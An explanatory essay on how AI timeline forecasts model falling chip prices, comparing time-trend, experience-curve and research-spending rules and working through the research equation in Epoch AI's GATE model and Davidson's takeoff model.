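# Modeling hardware price-performance gains as a return to research spending

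## Why AI forecasts need a model of chip prices

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. It matters to AI forecasters because developers have made AI systems more capable largely by using more computation to train them. A forecast of when AI could do most human work therefore includes, at least implicitly, a forecast of what computation will cost. Earlier forecasts measured how fast chips had been improving and extrapolated the trend. Since 2023, two economic models have instead treated the rate of improvement as a result of research spending, with more spending producing faster progress. This is closer to how the chip industry works, but it requires an estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces, which extrapolation did not need. The resulting forecasts depend heavily on the accuracy of that estimate.

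### What a dollar buys

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. The number of FLOP measures the amount of work in a computation, while FLOP per second measures speed. *GATE* (2025), which describes the research institute Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, estimates that the largest training run as of the start of 2025 had used roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

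The same paper uses Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI developers commonly use for training, as an example. It costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year, so each dollar of the purchase price yields roughly 10^18 FLOP per year. Epoch AI calls this quantity hardware efficiency, H. Other forecasters use total FLOP per dollar, which is H multiplied by the number of years the buyer keeps the chip running. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that figures of this kind commonly ignore running costs. Anyone who buys chips by the thousand also pays for cooling, power supply, fast connections and staff, so 10^18 is somewhat high for a real data centre.

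Better software gets more out of each operation. Studies cited by Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP spent with 2025 software may be worth ten spent with 2020 software. A figure in effective FLOP therefore needs a base year, which is 2020 for Davidson and 2025 for GATE. The measure is also rather crude. Epoch AI acknowledges that it reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension, although a given improvement may help more at one scale of training than at another, and that it leaves out the supply of data.

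### From a product to a date

Davidson writes the effective compute of the largest training run as a product of three factors:

effective training compute = spending on computation × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, and doubling any one of them has the same effect as doubling either of the others. Forecasting a date also requires an estimate of the full-automation requirement, which is the effective training compute that would suffice for AI to perform essentially all the tasks in the economy. Davidson's best guess for cognitive tasks is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 software, though he regards the true value as highly uncertain. The time until the requirement is met is the number of doublings of effective compute still needed, divided by the number of doublings per year.

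A simple calculation shows how much hardware price-performance matters. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^26 effective FLOP and the requirement is 10^36, which leaves ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to go. Suppose also that spending, price-performance and software each double every two and a half years. Each then adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, for a total of 0.36, and reaching the requirement takes about 28 years. If price-performance improves twice as fast, it takes 21 years. If price-performance stops improving, it takes 42. These figures are illustrative, but they show a difference of about two decades between the fast and stalled cases, with growth in spending and software unchanged.

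In both of the newer models, AI can automate some tasks before compute reaches the full requirement. Davidson assumes that AI could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks at 10^32 FLOP, four orders of magnitude below that requirement. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, from a threshold at which new automation begins up to the full requirement. Halfway between those points, measured in orders of magnitude, AI can do half of the tasks that were not already automated at the start. Partial automation affects chip prices because it raises world income, and some of that income can fund chip research well before compute reaches the full requirement.

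### The fixed trend

For years, forecasters extrapolated chip price trends instead of modelling them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote that computing power per dollar was usually said to have grown tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century (a doubling every 1.2 years), and that people extrapolated this trend to estimate when the hardware for an AI mind might become affordable. But the group's own measurement of the cheapest hardware, with data to 2017, found tenfold growth every 10 to 16 years (a doubling every three to five years). Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists two further doubling times, of 2.3 and 4.4 years. Forecasters who extrapolated still had to choose which historical period to use.

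The best-known forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra estimated how much computation training a transformative AI system would take with 2020 algorithms. She based her guesses on biology, including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and the computation all of evolution performed. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the resulting range spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. She then forecast hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend to estimate when somebody could afford the training run. Her central estimate was around 2050.

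According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she assumed that hardware FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100, after improving by six orders of magnitude. That is half as many orders of magnitude as the industry gained between the 1960s and the 2020s. At her rate, the improvement would take about fifty years, or twenty doublings, so the forecast for the first few decades depends almost entirely on the doubling time rather than the cap.

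Besides extrapolating the trend, Cotra listed improvements that could make computation about 144 times cheaper over some twenty years: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, a factor of 6 from designing chips for deep learning, and three factors of 2 from lower costs once designs change less often. That is a doubling in computation per dollar every 2.8 years, close to her assumption. One of the factors of 2 comes from chip firms spreading their research costs over more years of sales as progress slows. The forecast therefore includes research spending, but only as a cost that buyers stop paying. It does not model how less research would slow progress.

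Cotra considered her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the quantitative estimates in her report, and said she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected these caveats. Progress had been slower between 2008 and 2018 than before, which Cotra thought probably reflected diminishing returns in silicon manufacturing. But the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change of technology, so she forecast a rate between the two.

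Cotra's guess of a fixed trend in chip prices has held up well so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective that draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, finds her close on both hardware prices and spending. Her large error was in software. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the measured gain was 200 percent. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Because the large error was not in chip prices, these five years of results give little reason to replace the fixed trend.

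### What the trend leaves out

A fixed trend for chip price-performance ignores changes in research spending, a weakness that five years of ordinary progress could not test. If investors became convinced that AI would be profitable and multiplied spending on chip research by ten, the trend would still have FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years. It would give the same doubling time if a recession or a war cut that spending in half. A forecaster can change the doubling time by hand, but has no basis for deciding by how much.

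This gap is a problem because the forecasts themselves make it hard to believe that research spending will carry on as before. Epoch AI puts current spending on chip research at roughly $100 billion a year, while Davidson thinks that AI systems well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. If he is even roughly right, the money available for improving chips will not follow its past trend, and a price trend fitted to past spending will become unreliable just when the forecast starts to matter.

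The opposite worry is that the steady trend may depend on spending that cannot keep growing. A reader replying to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* illustrated this with chip factories, whose cost doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes perhaps 25 years to double. The chipmaker TSMC opened a $17 billion factory in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year by around 2080. Nobody expects this to happen, and factories are not research, but the same arithmetic applies to any input whose cost grows faster than the economy.

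Economists call the theory that fits this situation semi-endogenous growth. "Endogenous" means that the model itself explains progress, as the result of people doing research. The "semi" is there because improvements get harder to find, so a fixed research effort yields slower and slower growth, and a steady rate requires an effort that keeps rising. On this view, the historical trend in chip prices stayed straight because the industry spent more on research each decade. If research budgets grew faster, chips would improve faster for a time, and if budgets were frozen, progress would slow without stopping. How much faster chips would improve, and how soon progress would slow, depends on the constants in an equation that links research spending to the growth of price-performance.

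### Two models with research inside

Tom Davidson built the first of the two models, the Full Takeoff Model, at Open Philanthropy and published it in June 2023; staff at Epoch AI wrote the code. He started from Cotra's framework and joined it to economic models of automation. The user supplies the full-automation requirement, the distance between partial and full automation, the growth of human investment, the returns to hardware and software research, and the degree to which tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* centres on three production functions, formulas that turn labour, capital and effective compute into ordinary goods, hardware research and software research. At each step, a computer program calculates the largest affordable training run, then uses it to calculate the share of tasks AI can do, and uses that share to calculate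 the next step's software, FLOP per dollar and spending. The program produces yearly paths for all of these and for world output, together with a date for full automation (the median was in the mid-2040s). Davidson himself considers investment the model's weak point, because he does not model why anyone invests. He instead assumes that spending growth jumps when the world "wakes up" to AI, which in his best guess happens once AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, and he calls such assumptions "hacky".

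Epoch AI released GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. Its three linked parts cover the development of AI, the automation of tasks and the wider economy. An imaginary social planner, who wants people to consume as much as possible over time, divides each year's world output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides the available computation between training AI and running it. The user sets the starting values and the technical constants, such as the full-automation requirement and the returns to research, and gets back paths for investment, automation and economic growth, typically over 80 years. Because the planner has perfect foresight, it doesn't invest much like a real investor. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the web page that launched the model, reports that with the default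 settings the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

### Old chips and new software

One complication lies hidden in the three-factor product, where hardware and software look interchangeable. A better algorithm makes every chip already in place more useful on the day its owner adopts it. A better chip design does nothing for the chips that people already own. GATE has this difference in its rule for the stock of effective compute, C:

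change in C per year = C × (growth rate of S) − δC + I × H × S

S is software efficiency, δ is the share of chips that wear out or become obsolete each year, and I is yearly investment in new hardware, minus any extra cost of expanding quickly. Software growth multiplies the whole stock in the first term. Hardware efficiency, H, appears only in the last term, where it multiplies new purchases.

Suppose a company's chips perform 100 units of computation a year. It loses 30 percent of them annually, the rate that Epoch AI uses, and buys 30 units to replace them. If software efficiency doubles, the company immediately has 200 effective units. If hardware efficiency doubles and its budget stays the same, it buys 60 units a year instead. Its total rises to 130 after one year, 151 after two and 166 after three, gradually approaching 200. Half of the gain takes about two years. The lag is shorter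 in a boom, because a company buying many more chips each year owns mostly recent ones.

Real delays are longer because manufacturers must first produce the new design. Davidson includes a lag between hardware research and the production of leading chips because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build a factory. Chip research in the last year or two before a forecast AI milestone can therefore contribute little to reaching it, regardless of spending, while an algorithm found in the same period contributes in full.

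## Three explanations of falling chip prices: time, production and research

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both attribute gains in hardware efficiency to research. But chip prices have also fallen as time passed and as factories made far more chips than before. Forecasters can therefore use time, production or research to predict prices. These three methods give very similar results for past prices, but different predictions of what would happen if spending suddenly rose.

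### The three rules

The time rule goes by the name of Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel. In its original form the law concerned the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which doubled about every two years. Forecasters now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. For hardware efficiency, H, it reads:

H = H₀ × e^(g × t)

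H₀ is the efficiency at the start, t is the number of years since then, and g is the yearly growth rate, about 0.28 for a doubling every two and a half years. The older forecasts used this fixed trend, with time as the only input. Epoch AI fitted it to 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI systems) released between 2006 and 2021. Their computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

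The experience rule goes back to Theodore Wright, who found in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled:

H = H₀ × (Z / Z₀)^b

Z is cumulative production, meaning every unit made so far, and Z₀ is its starting value. Each doubling of Z divides the cost by 2^b, so the exponent converts into a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls per doubling:

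learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20 percent, and an exponent of 1 gives 50 percent.

The research rule has the same form, with research in place of production:

H = H₀ × (K / K₀)^r

K is all the research done so far, and r, the returns to research, is the percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% growth in K. GATE uses a more flexible version, in which a sudden burst of research can also achieve less than the same amount of research spread over many years.

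### Sahal's observation

In 1979 Sahal noticed that the time rule and the experience rule become the same equation if production grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production grows at a constant rate z, so that Z = Z₀ × e^(z × t). Putting this into the experience rule gives:

H = H₀ × e^(b × z × t)

This is the time rule with g = b × z. If K grows at a constant rate k, the research rule also becomes the time rule, with g = r × k.

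Suppose price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, cumulative production every 2 years and cumulative research every 10 years. Over a decade, the time rule gives four doublings of H. Production doubles five times, so the experience rule also gives four doublings of H if b is 0.8. Research doubles once, so the research rule gives four if r is 4. All three rules predict a sixteenfold gain and follow the same curve throughout the decade. A good fit to past chip prices is therefore no evidence that production, research or anything else caused them to fall.

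Real data come close to this ideal case. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) give figures for transistors over 38 years. Cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.582 a year and their estimate of b was 0.849, which implies that cost fell at a rate of 0.494 a year. The rate they measured directly was 0.498, a fall of about 39 percent a year.

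### Forecasting contests

Historical data might still favour one rule if that rule forecasts better than the others. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested this by hindcasting in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They picked a past year, fitted each rule only to the data before it, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year in data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of records.

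Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas: the time rule, the experience rule, the experience rule with a one-year delay, a rule based on each year's production alone, and two rules that each combined two variables. The experience rule forecast best, but the time rule was nearly as accurate. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The rule based on yearly production did noticeably worse over short periods, which Nagy and colleagues take as a sign that practice matters as well as factory size. None of the six formulas included research spending, so the comparison did not test the research rule.

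Sahal's observation explains the near tie, because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues could not separate the two rules because their database had too few technologies whose production grew in any other way. They suspect that the time rule would be less accurate than the production rule over longer periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over such periods.

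Four years later, Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, forecasting up to 20 years ahead from only six years of data. For the experience rule, they used the industry's actual later production, which a real forecaster would not know. Even with this advantage, the experience rule did only slightly better than the time rule, and the two usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

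They also worked out why production data help so little. A cumulative total smooths out yearly swings in production. If yearly production grows at about 10 percent with a volatility of 10 percentage points, the growth of the cumulative total has a volatility of only about 2 percentage points. A forecaster therefore learns little more from cumulative production than from the date.

For business as usual, then, the time rule is good enough, and forecasters know roughly how wrong it tends to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated it as a trend with random yearly shocks and tested the size of its errors on 53 technologies. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is:

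v² × (τ + τ² / m)

Here v is the yearly volatility of cost, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The first term reflects the accumulation of future shocks, and the second reflects error in estimating the trend. With the transistor's volatility of 0.24 and 37 past changes, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 2.3. The forecast is still informative, because the trend predicts that cost will fall by a factor of about 145 over that period. But the formula assumes that the future resembles the past apart from random shocks, so it does not account for a deliberate tenfold increase in spending.

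### Ten times the sales, or ten times the research

The three rules predict different results in two thought experiments. In the first, customers buy ten times as many chips as usual for a year, all of today's design, while research continues at its normal pace. In the second, the industry does ten times its usual research for a year, while sales continue at their normal pace. The table uses the round numbers from above, with b = 0.8 and r = 4, so all three rules imply exactly the same price history until the experiment starts.

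| Rule | Gain in FLOP per dollar in a normal year | Ten times the sales | Ten times the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Experience | 1.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Research | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 8.7-fold |

The experience figure comes from adding ten years' worth of normal sales to the cumulative total, which then grows 5.1-fold instead of 1.4-fold. The research figure comes from the research stock growing by 72 percent instead of 7 percent, which raises efficiency almost ninefold because r is 4.

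Neither of the large numbers is credible. Chip engineers cannot do ten years of work in one if each step depends on the last, and making ten times as many chips does not teach a manufacturer ten times as much. The direction of each effect is more credible than its size. The choice of explanation also matters in a model of AI investment, because under the experience rule companies' spending on chips for their data centres lowers the price of later chips as a by-product, while in *GATE* it does not.

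A real AI boom would raise sales and research together, so it would not settle the question either.

### Counting experience in FLOP

The experience rule becomes circular if a forecaster measures cumulative production in FLOP, as they might well do because H measures FLOP per dollar. The computing capacity sold in a year equals customers' spending multiplied by H, so H partly determines the experience that is supposed to explain it. If a new design doubles H, the same spending buys twice as many FLOP, and the forecaster counts the improvement as extra experience.

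The transistor figures show how large this effect can be. Yearly production grew at a rate of 0.585, or about 80 percent a year, while the price of a transistor fell at a rate of 0.498. Spending is price times quantity, so real spending on transistors grew at a rate of only 0.087, or about 9 percent a year. Arithmetically, the fall in price accounts for about 85 percent of the growth in production.

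A little calculus removes the circularity. Yearly growth in Z equals yearly spending times H, and H is proportional to Z^b. If b is below 1 and D is the total number of dollars that customers have ever spent on chips, then once D is large compared with early sales:

H is proportional to D^(b / (1 − b))

An experience curve in FLOP is therefore an experience curve in dollars with a larger exponent. An exponent of 0.32 becomes only 0.47, but 0.80 becomes 4 and 0.85 becomes 5.7. Doubling cumulative spending raises efficiency 16-fold with an exponent of 4 and about 50-fold with 5.7, although few data sets are precise enough to distinguish 0.80 from 0.85. If b, the exponent in FLOP, is above 1, efficiency becomes infinite after a finite amount of spending. It is safer to count something that a better design does not inflate, such as the wafers (discs of silicon on which factories print chips)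 that a factory has processed.

### What factories learn

The case for the experience rule is strongest inside the factory. Chipmaking demands extreme precision and cleanliness, and a large share of the first chips of any new type do not work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that a manufacturer may throw away as much as 90 percent of its early output, but that practice can cut this to less than 10 percent. A wafer costs about the same to process whether its chips work or not, so raising the yield (the share of chips that work) from 10 to 90 percent cuts the cost of each working chip to about a ninth.

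To measure how fast firms learn, Irwin and Klenow used quarterly figures from 1974 to 1992 on 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. Because firms do not publish their production costs, they inferred them from market prices and each firm's share of sales, assuming that firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Learning rates averaged 20 percent across the generations, lower than the 28 percent that people in the industry usually quoted, which was based on prices from 1964 to 1975. A firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another firm.

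Practice can lower the cost of a single design only so far. At a learning rate of 20 percent, cutting the cost to a ninth takes about ten doublings of output, or roughly a thousandfold increase. By then the yield is 90 percent, and a perfect yield would lower the cost by only another tenth. Prices have fallen for decades, far longer than the three to five years that a generation of memory chips lasted in this period. Either what manufacturers learn from one generation carries over to the next, or most of the long-run gain comes from something other than practice.

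The evidence on carry-over is mixed. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM made a real difference to the next in only two of seven cases. Seven firms with no experience of making DRAM successfully entered the market around the time of the 64K generation, while five experienced firms left. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, calls learning between generations "pervasive" in EPROMs, another type of memory chip.

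In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) use more recent data on the prices that chip designers paid to outside factories from 2004 to 2019. The data include processors but not memory, which makes them a better guide to AI chips. They estimate a learning rate of around 22 percent, and find that experience with one technology also lowers the cost of others at the same supplier. These results favour the experience rule more than the DRAM results do, although the data identify only the country of each factory, so the "supplier" is a country's whole industry.

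### Where new designs come from

The main argument for the research rule is that practice with an old process does not produce a new one. According to Goldberg and colleagues, making the lines on a chip 30 percent narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area, and moving to larger wafers cuts the cost per chip by about 30 percent. A factory that keeps repeating its existing process will get fewer defects, but its lines will not get narrower. Narrower lines require a project with a budget and a team, new equipment, and often years of work before the first sale.

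Comparing one generation's mature chips with the next generation's leads to the same conclusion. Both have high yields, so most of the difference in cost must come from the design and the process. The memory-chip estimates fit this view. Lafond and colleagues find an exponent of 0.68 for DRAM over 37 years, which is a learning rate of 38 percent. That is almost twice the average that Irwin and Klenow found within single generations. A 37-year record includes the jumps between designs, so fitting an experience curve to it counts the gains from those jumps as gains from production. Part of the gap between the two estimates may also come from different ways of counting output.

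Some of what economists measure as experience is probably also research. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that chip factories raise their yields through deliberate work, not automatically as volume grows. If so, a company that made ten times as many chips without assigning more engineers to study the failures would gain much less than the experience rule predicts. Goldberg and colleagues find that suppliers also learn from production in other countries, but they note that this effect may include better equipment for printing circuits, which reaches factories in several countries at once. The companies that build this equipment spend heavily on research, which a count of wafers does not measure.

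Sales in turn pay for research. They also encourage it, according to an argument by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen that Lafond and colleagues cite. In this argument, experience lowers costs largely because a firm that has sold a lot expects to sell more, which makes research worth the money. If chip companies always spent the same share of their revenue on research, cumulative research would be a fixed fraction of cumulative sales in dollars, and the two rules would make the same predictions even in a boom. They would differ only if that share changed, for example because of a government research programme or a collapse in profits.

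Falling prices can also cause production to rise, rather than the other way around. Irwin and Klenow assume that a 1 percent fall in the price of a memory chip raises the quantity sold by 1.8 percent, which is in the middle of earlier estimates. Suppose that chips became cheaper for reasons unrelated to learning from production, and that lower prices were the only cause of rising sales. Production would grow 1.8 times as fast as prices fell. An economist who plotted cost against cumulative production would find an exponent of 1/1.8, or 0.56, and would report a learning rate of 32 percent, even though no learning had occurred.

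### Using both

Since practice and research both lower costs, the obvious step is to put both in one equation. Energy modellers have done this for technologies such as wind turbines and solar panels, where governments have to choose between funding research and subsidising installation. They call the result a two-factor learning curve:

H = H₀ × (Z / Z₀)^b × (K / K₀)^c

The exponent b measures the effect of production with research held constant, and c measures the effect of research with production held constant, so in principle the equation answers both thought experiments. But Sahal's observation applies here too. If production and research both grow exponentially, the equation reduces to g = b × z + c × k, and we have only one historical number, g, from which to work out two exponents. With the round numbers from earlier, b = 0.8 and c = 0 fit the past perfectly, but so do b = 0.4 and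 c = 2, or b = 0 and c = 4. Yet a year of tenfold research raises efficiency 1.3-fold with the first pair, 3.4-fold with the second and 8.7-fold with the third.

Only periods in which production and research grew at different rates can help distinguish between these explanations, and real records contain few such periods. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a formula that combined time and cumulative production. It matched past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from their final comparison. Lafond and colleagues also warn that a second exponent often makes forecasts worse when records are as short as most of theirs.

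The memory-chip study shows the same difficulty. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with experience, the average learning rate fell only from about 20 percent to 18 percent. But the estimate for the 1M generation fell from 18.4 percent to 1.3 percent and the 16M estimate from 16.0 to 6.7, while the 4M estimate rose from 18.7 to 31.5. The average may well be sound, but the individual estimates show how easily a statistical method can shift credit from one cause to another when prices fall and output rises in every quarter.

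GATE and the Full Takeoff Model avoid the problem by leaving production out, which amounts to setting b to zero. If practice caused part of the past fall in cost, such models attribute that part to research and overestimate the gains from a research boom. The transistor data allow a rough estimate of this error. Suppose the true learning rate from practice is 20 percent, so b is 0.32. If experience accumulates with real spending, which grew 9 percent a year, practice accounts for about 6 percent of the long-run fall in cost, and a research-only model overstates r by about the same percentage. If every transistor counts as experience, however, practice accounts for 38 percent, and the research-only estimate of r is 1.6 times the true value.

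## The research equation, term by term

A model that attributes all improvement in chips to research needs a rule for how fast a given budget improves chips, and for how much slower the same budget works once the easier improvements are behind it. *GATE* puts both into one equation:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × E^λ

H is again hardware efficiency, and E is research spending in dollars per year. The Greek letters are constants the modeller must choose, and most of the disagreement between forecasts of chip prices comes from different choices of λ and φ.

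### What each term does

The duplication exponent, λ, controls how strongly progress responds to current spending. If λ were 1, doubling the budget would double the growth rate. GATE's default is 0.14, so doubling the budget raises the growth rate by only 10 percent, and a tenfold budget raises it by 38 percent. The usual reason for a value below 1 is that people working on the same problem at the same time repeat one another's work.

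The fishing-out exponent, φ, controls how much harder research becomes as chips improve. At the default of 0.0769 and with constant spending, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 5 percent, and a tenfold improvement lowers it by 16 percent. A negative φ would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier, which economists call "standing on shoulders". This may well describe some young technologies, but GATE's suggested range for hardware, 0.01 to 1, excludes negative values.

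The remaining constant, θ, converts dollars and FLOP into a growth rate, so its value depends on the units. If Epoch AI had measured research spending in billions of dollars instead of dollars, θ would be 3.5 instead of 0.192, and every forecast would be the same.

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995, with total factor productivity in place of H. Total factor productivity is the part of an economy's output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Earlier growth models were the special case φ = 0, in which each 1 percent improvement took the same amount of research as the one before, so a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a fixed rate for ever. Jones let φ take other values, and a positive φ gives the semi-endogenous growth described earlier. Other economists later applied his equation to single technologies. Epoch AI's *Do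 the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses it for chess programs and image recognition, with β in place of φ.

The equation uses H itself to measure how much engineers have already discovered, so a tenfold gain in efficiency makes further progress harder by the same amount whether the gain took five years or fifty.

### Choosing the numbers

GATE starts its simulations at the beginning of 2025 with these values:

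| Quantity | Default | Range suggested to users |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency, H | 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar | 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Research spending, E | $100 billion a year | $10 billion to $1 trillion |
| Duplication exponent, λ | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
| Fishing-out exponent, φ | 0.0769 | 0.01 to 1 |
| Scaling constant, θ | 0.192 | 0.001 to 1,000 |

Epoch AI sets the starting growth rate to the recent trend of 27.5 percent a year, compounded continuously. At that rate, H rises by 32 percent over a full year and doubles every two and a half years.

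The starting growth rate determines θ. Rearranging the equation gives:

θ = 0.275 × (10^18)^0.0769 × (10^11)^(−0.14) = 0.275 × 24.2 × 0.0288 = 0.192

The model therefore reproduces the present rate of progress with any exponents, as long as the user recalculates θ each time. Its match to 2025 chip prices is no evidence for λ = 0.14 or φ = 0.0769. The range for θ is wide because θ has to offset any change in the exponents, which apply to numbers as large as 10^11 and 10^18, so a small change in either exponent changes θ by a large factor.

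It is often easier to divide the equation by its own starting values, which removes θ altogether:

growth rate of H = 0.275 × (H / H₀)^(−0.0769) × (E / E₀)^0.14

H₀ and E₀ are the values at the start. In this form only multiples of today's efficiency and today's spending matter.

The $100 billion for E₀ is a rough estimate. Epoch AI looked up the 2022 research budgets of five companies: $17.5 billion at Intel, $5.5 billion at TSMC, $5.3 billion at Nvidia, $5 billion at AMD and $3.4 billion at ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits. It then assumed that about 100 firms do significant chip research and that their budgets follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm spends half as much as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is about 5.2, and 5.2 times Intel's budget is about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up.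 (This 5.2 has nothing to do with the returns of 5.2 that come up below.)

The pattern fits the five known firms fairly well. It predicts total spending of $40 billion for them, and they spent about $37 billion. But more than half of the estimate comes from the other 95 firms, whose budgets Epoch AI did not look up.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind the Full Takeoff Model, uses a similar amount, about $80 billion for 2022, but takes it from an industry figure for semiconductor research. He notes that a narrower definition, covering only chip designs for AI, might give a few billion dollars, while a broad one covering all of computing and electronics would give about $400 billion. He expects the narrow definition to matter more in the short term, when firms can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and the broad one over decades, when progress may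 need new kinds of computer.

The size of E₀ matters because it determines how large an increase a given future budget represents. Suppose an AI boom raises chip research spending to $1 trillion a year. If today's figure is $100 billion, that is a tenfold increase, and growth speeds up by 38 percent. If today's figure is $10 billion, it is a hundredfold increase, and growth speeds up by 91 percent. A tenfold error in E₀ therefore changes the result noticeably, but by much less than a factor of ten, because λ is so small.

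### How fast spending must grow

Suppose that H grows at a steady rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then be constant as well. H^(−φ) shrinks at φ times the growth rate of H, while E^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of spending, and the product is constant only if the two cancel:

φ × growth rate of H = λ × growth rate of E

Dividing by φ gives the long-run rule:

growth rate of H = (λ / φ) × growth rate of E

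The ratio λ / φ is the returns to research, r. The constant θ does not affect the long-run growth rate, so a permanent improvement in laboratory productivity makes chips better at every date but does not make them improve faster in the long run. If spending stops growing, the long-run growth rate is zero. For comparison, Epoch AI cites an estimate of r of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, which means that 1 percent growth in research effort eventually produces only about a third of a percent growth in productivity.

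With GATE's defaults, r is 0.14 / 0.0769, or 1.8. To keep hardware efficiency growing at 27.5 percent a year, research spending would have to grow at 15 percent a year indefinitely. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, real spending on chip research has recently grown at only 4 or 5 percent a year. At 5 percent, the long-run rule implies that H would grow about 9 percent a year, a third of the present rate.

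However, the growth rate of H approaches its long-run value slowly in this model. If spending grows at 5 percent a year and nothing else changes, the growth rate of H falls from 27.5 percent to 24 percent after ten years and is still 17 percent after fifty. The long-run rate depends on the ratio r, but the exponents are so small that r has little effect on growth over the next decade or two.

### A frozen budget

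What happens if spending does not grow at all? With E fixed, calculus gives an exact answer. Multiplying the equation by H^φ and by a short interval of time, dt, puts everything that involves H on one side:

H^(φ − 1) × dH = θ × E^λ × dt

Adding up both sides from the start to year t gives:

H(t)^φ = H(0)^φ + φ × θ × E^λ × t

Now divide by H(0)^φ. The starting growth rate, g, equals θ × E^λ × H(0)^(−φ), so the result simplifies to:

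H(t) = H(0) × (1 + φ × g × t)^(1/φ)

With the default values and ten years, φ × g × t is 0.0769 × 0.275 × 10, or 0.211. Adding 1 and raising the result to the power 1/φ, or 13.0, gives 12.1, so chips become about 12 times as efficient in a decade. A fixed trend of 27.5 percent a year would make them about 16 times as efficient (e^2.75).

The gap is small because φ is small. As φ approaches zero, the formula turns into the exponential e^(g × t), which is the fixed trend. With φ at 0.0769, the growth rate falls from 27.5 percent to 22.7 percent over the ten years, and it takes 47 years to fall by half. So if research spending doesn't grow, GATE's equation gives a forecast for the next decade quite close to the old extrapolations.

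These calculations and the ones that follow leave out GATE's ceiling on hardware efficiency, which slows growth further as H approaches a physical limit.

### Ten times the money

If the budget jumps from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and stays there for ten years, the starting growth rate becomes 0.275 × 10^0.14, or 38 percent. The same formula then gives (1 + 0.0769 × 0.380 × 10)^13.0, or about 28. The extra $9 trillion of research makes chips 28 times as efficient instead of 12 times, so at the end of the decade a dollar buys about 2.3 times as much computation as it would have with the $100 billion budget.

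With λ = 0.4 in place of 0.14, the jump raises the starting growth rate to 69 percent, and the formula gives about 250. (For a fair comparison, growth before the jump must still be 27.5 percent, which requires lowering θ to about 0.00027, below the range GATE suggests.) The extra $9 trillion now makes computation about 21 times cheaper than the ordinary budget would, and the only changed assumption is how well chip research absorbs extra money.

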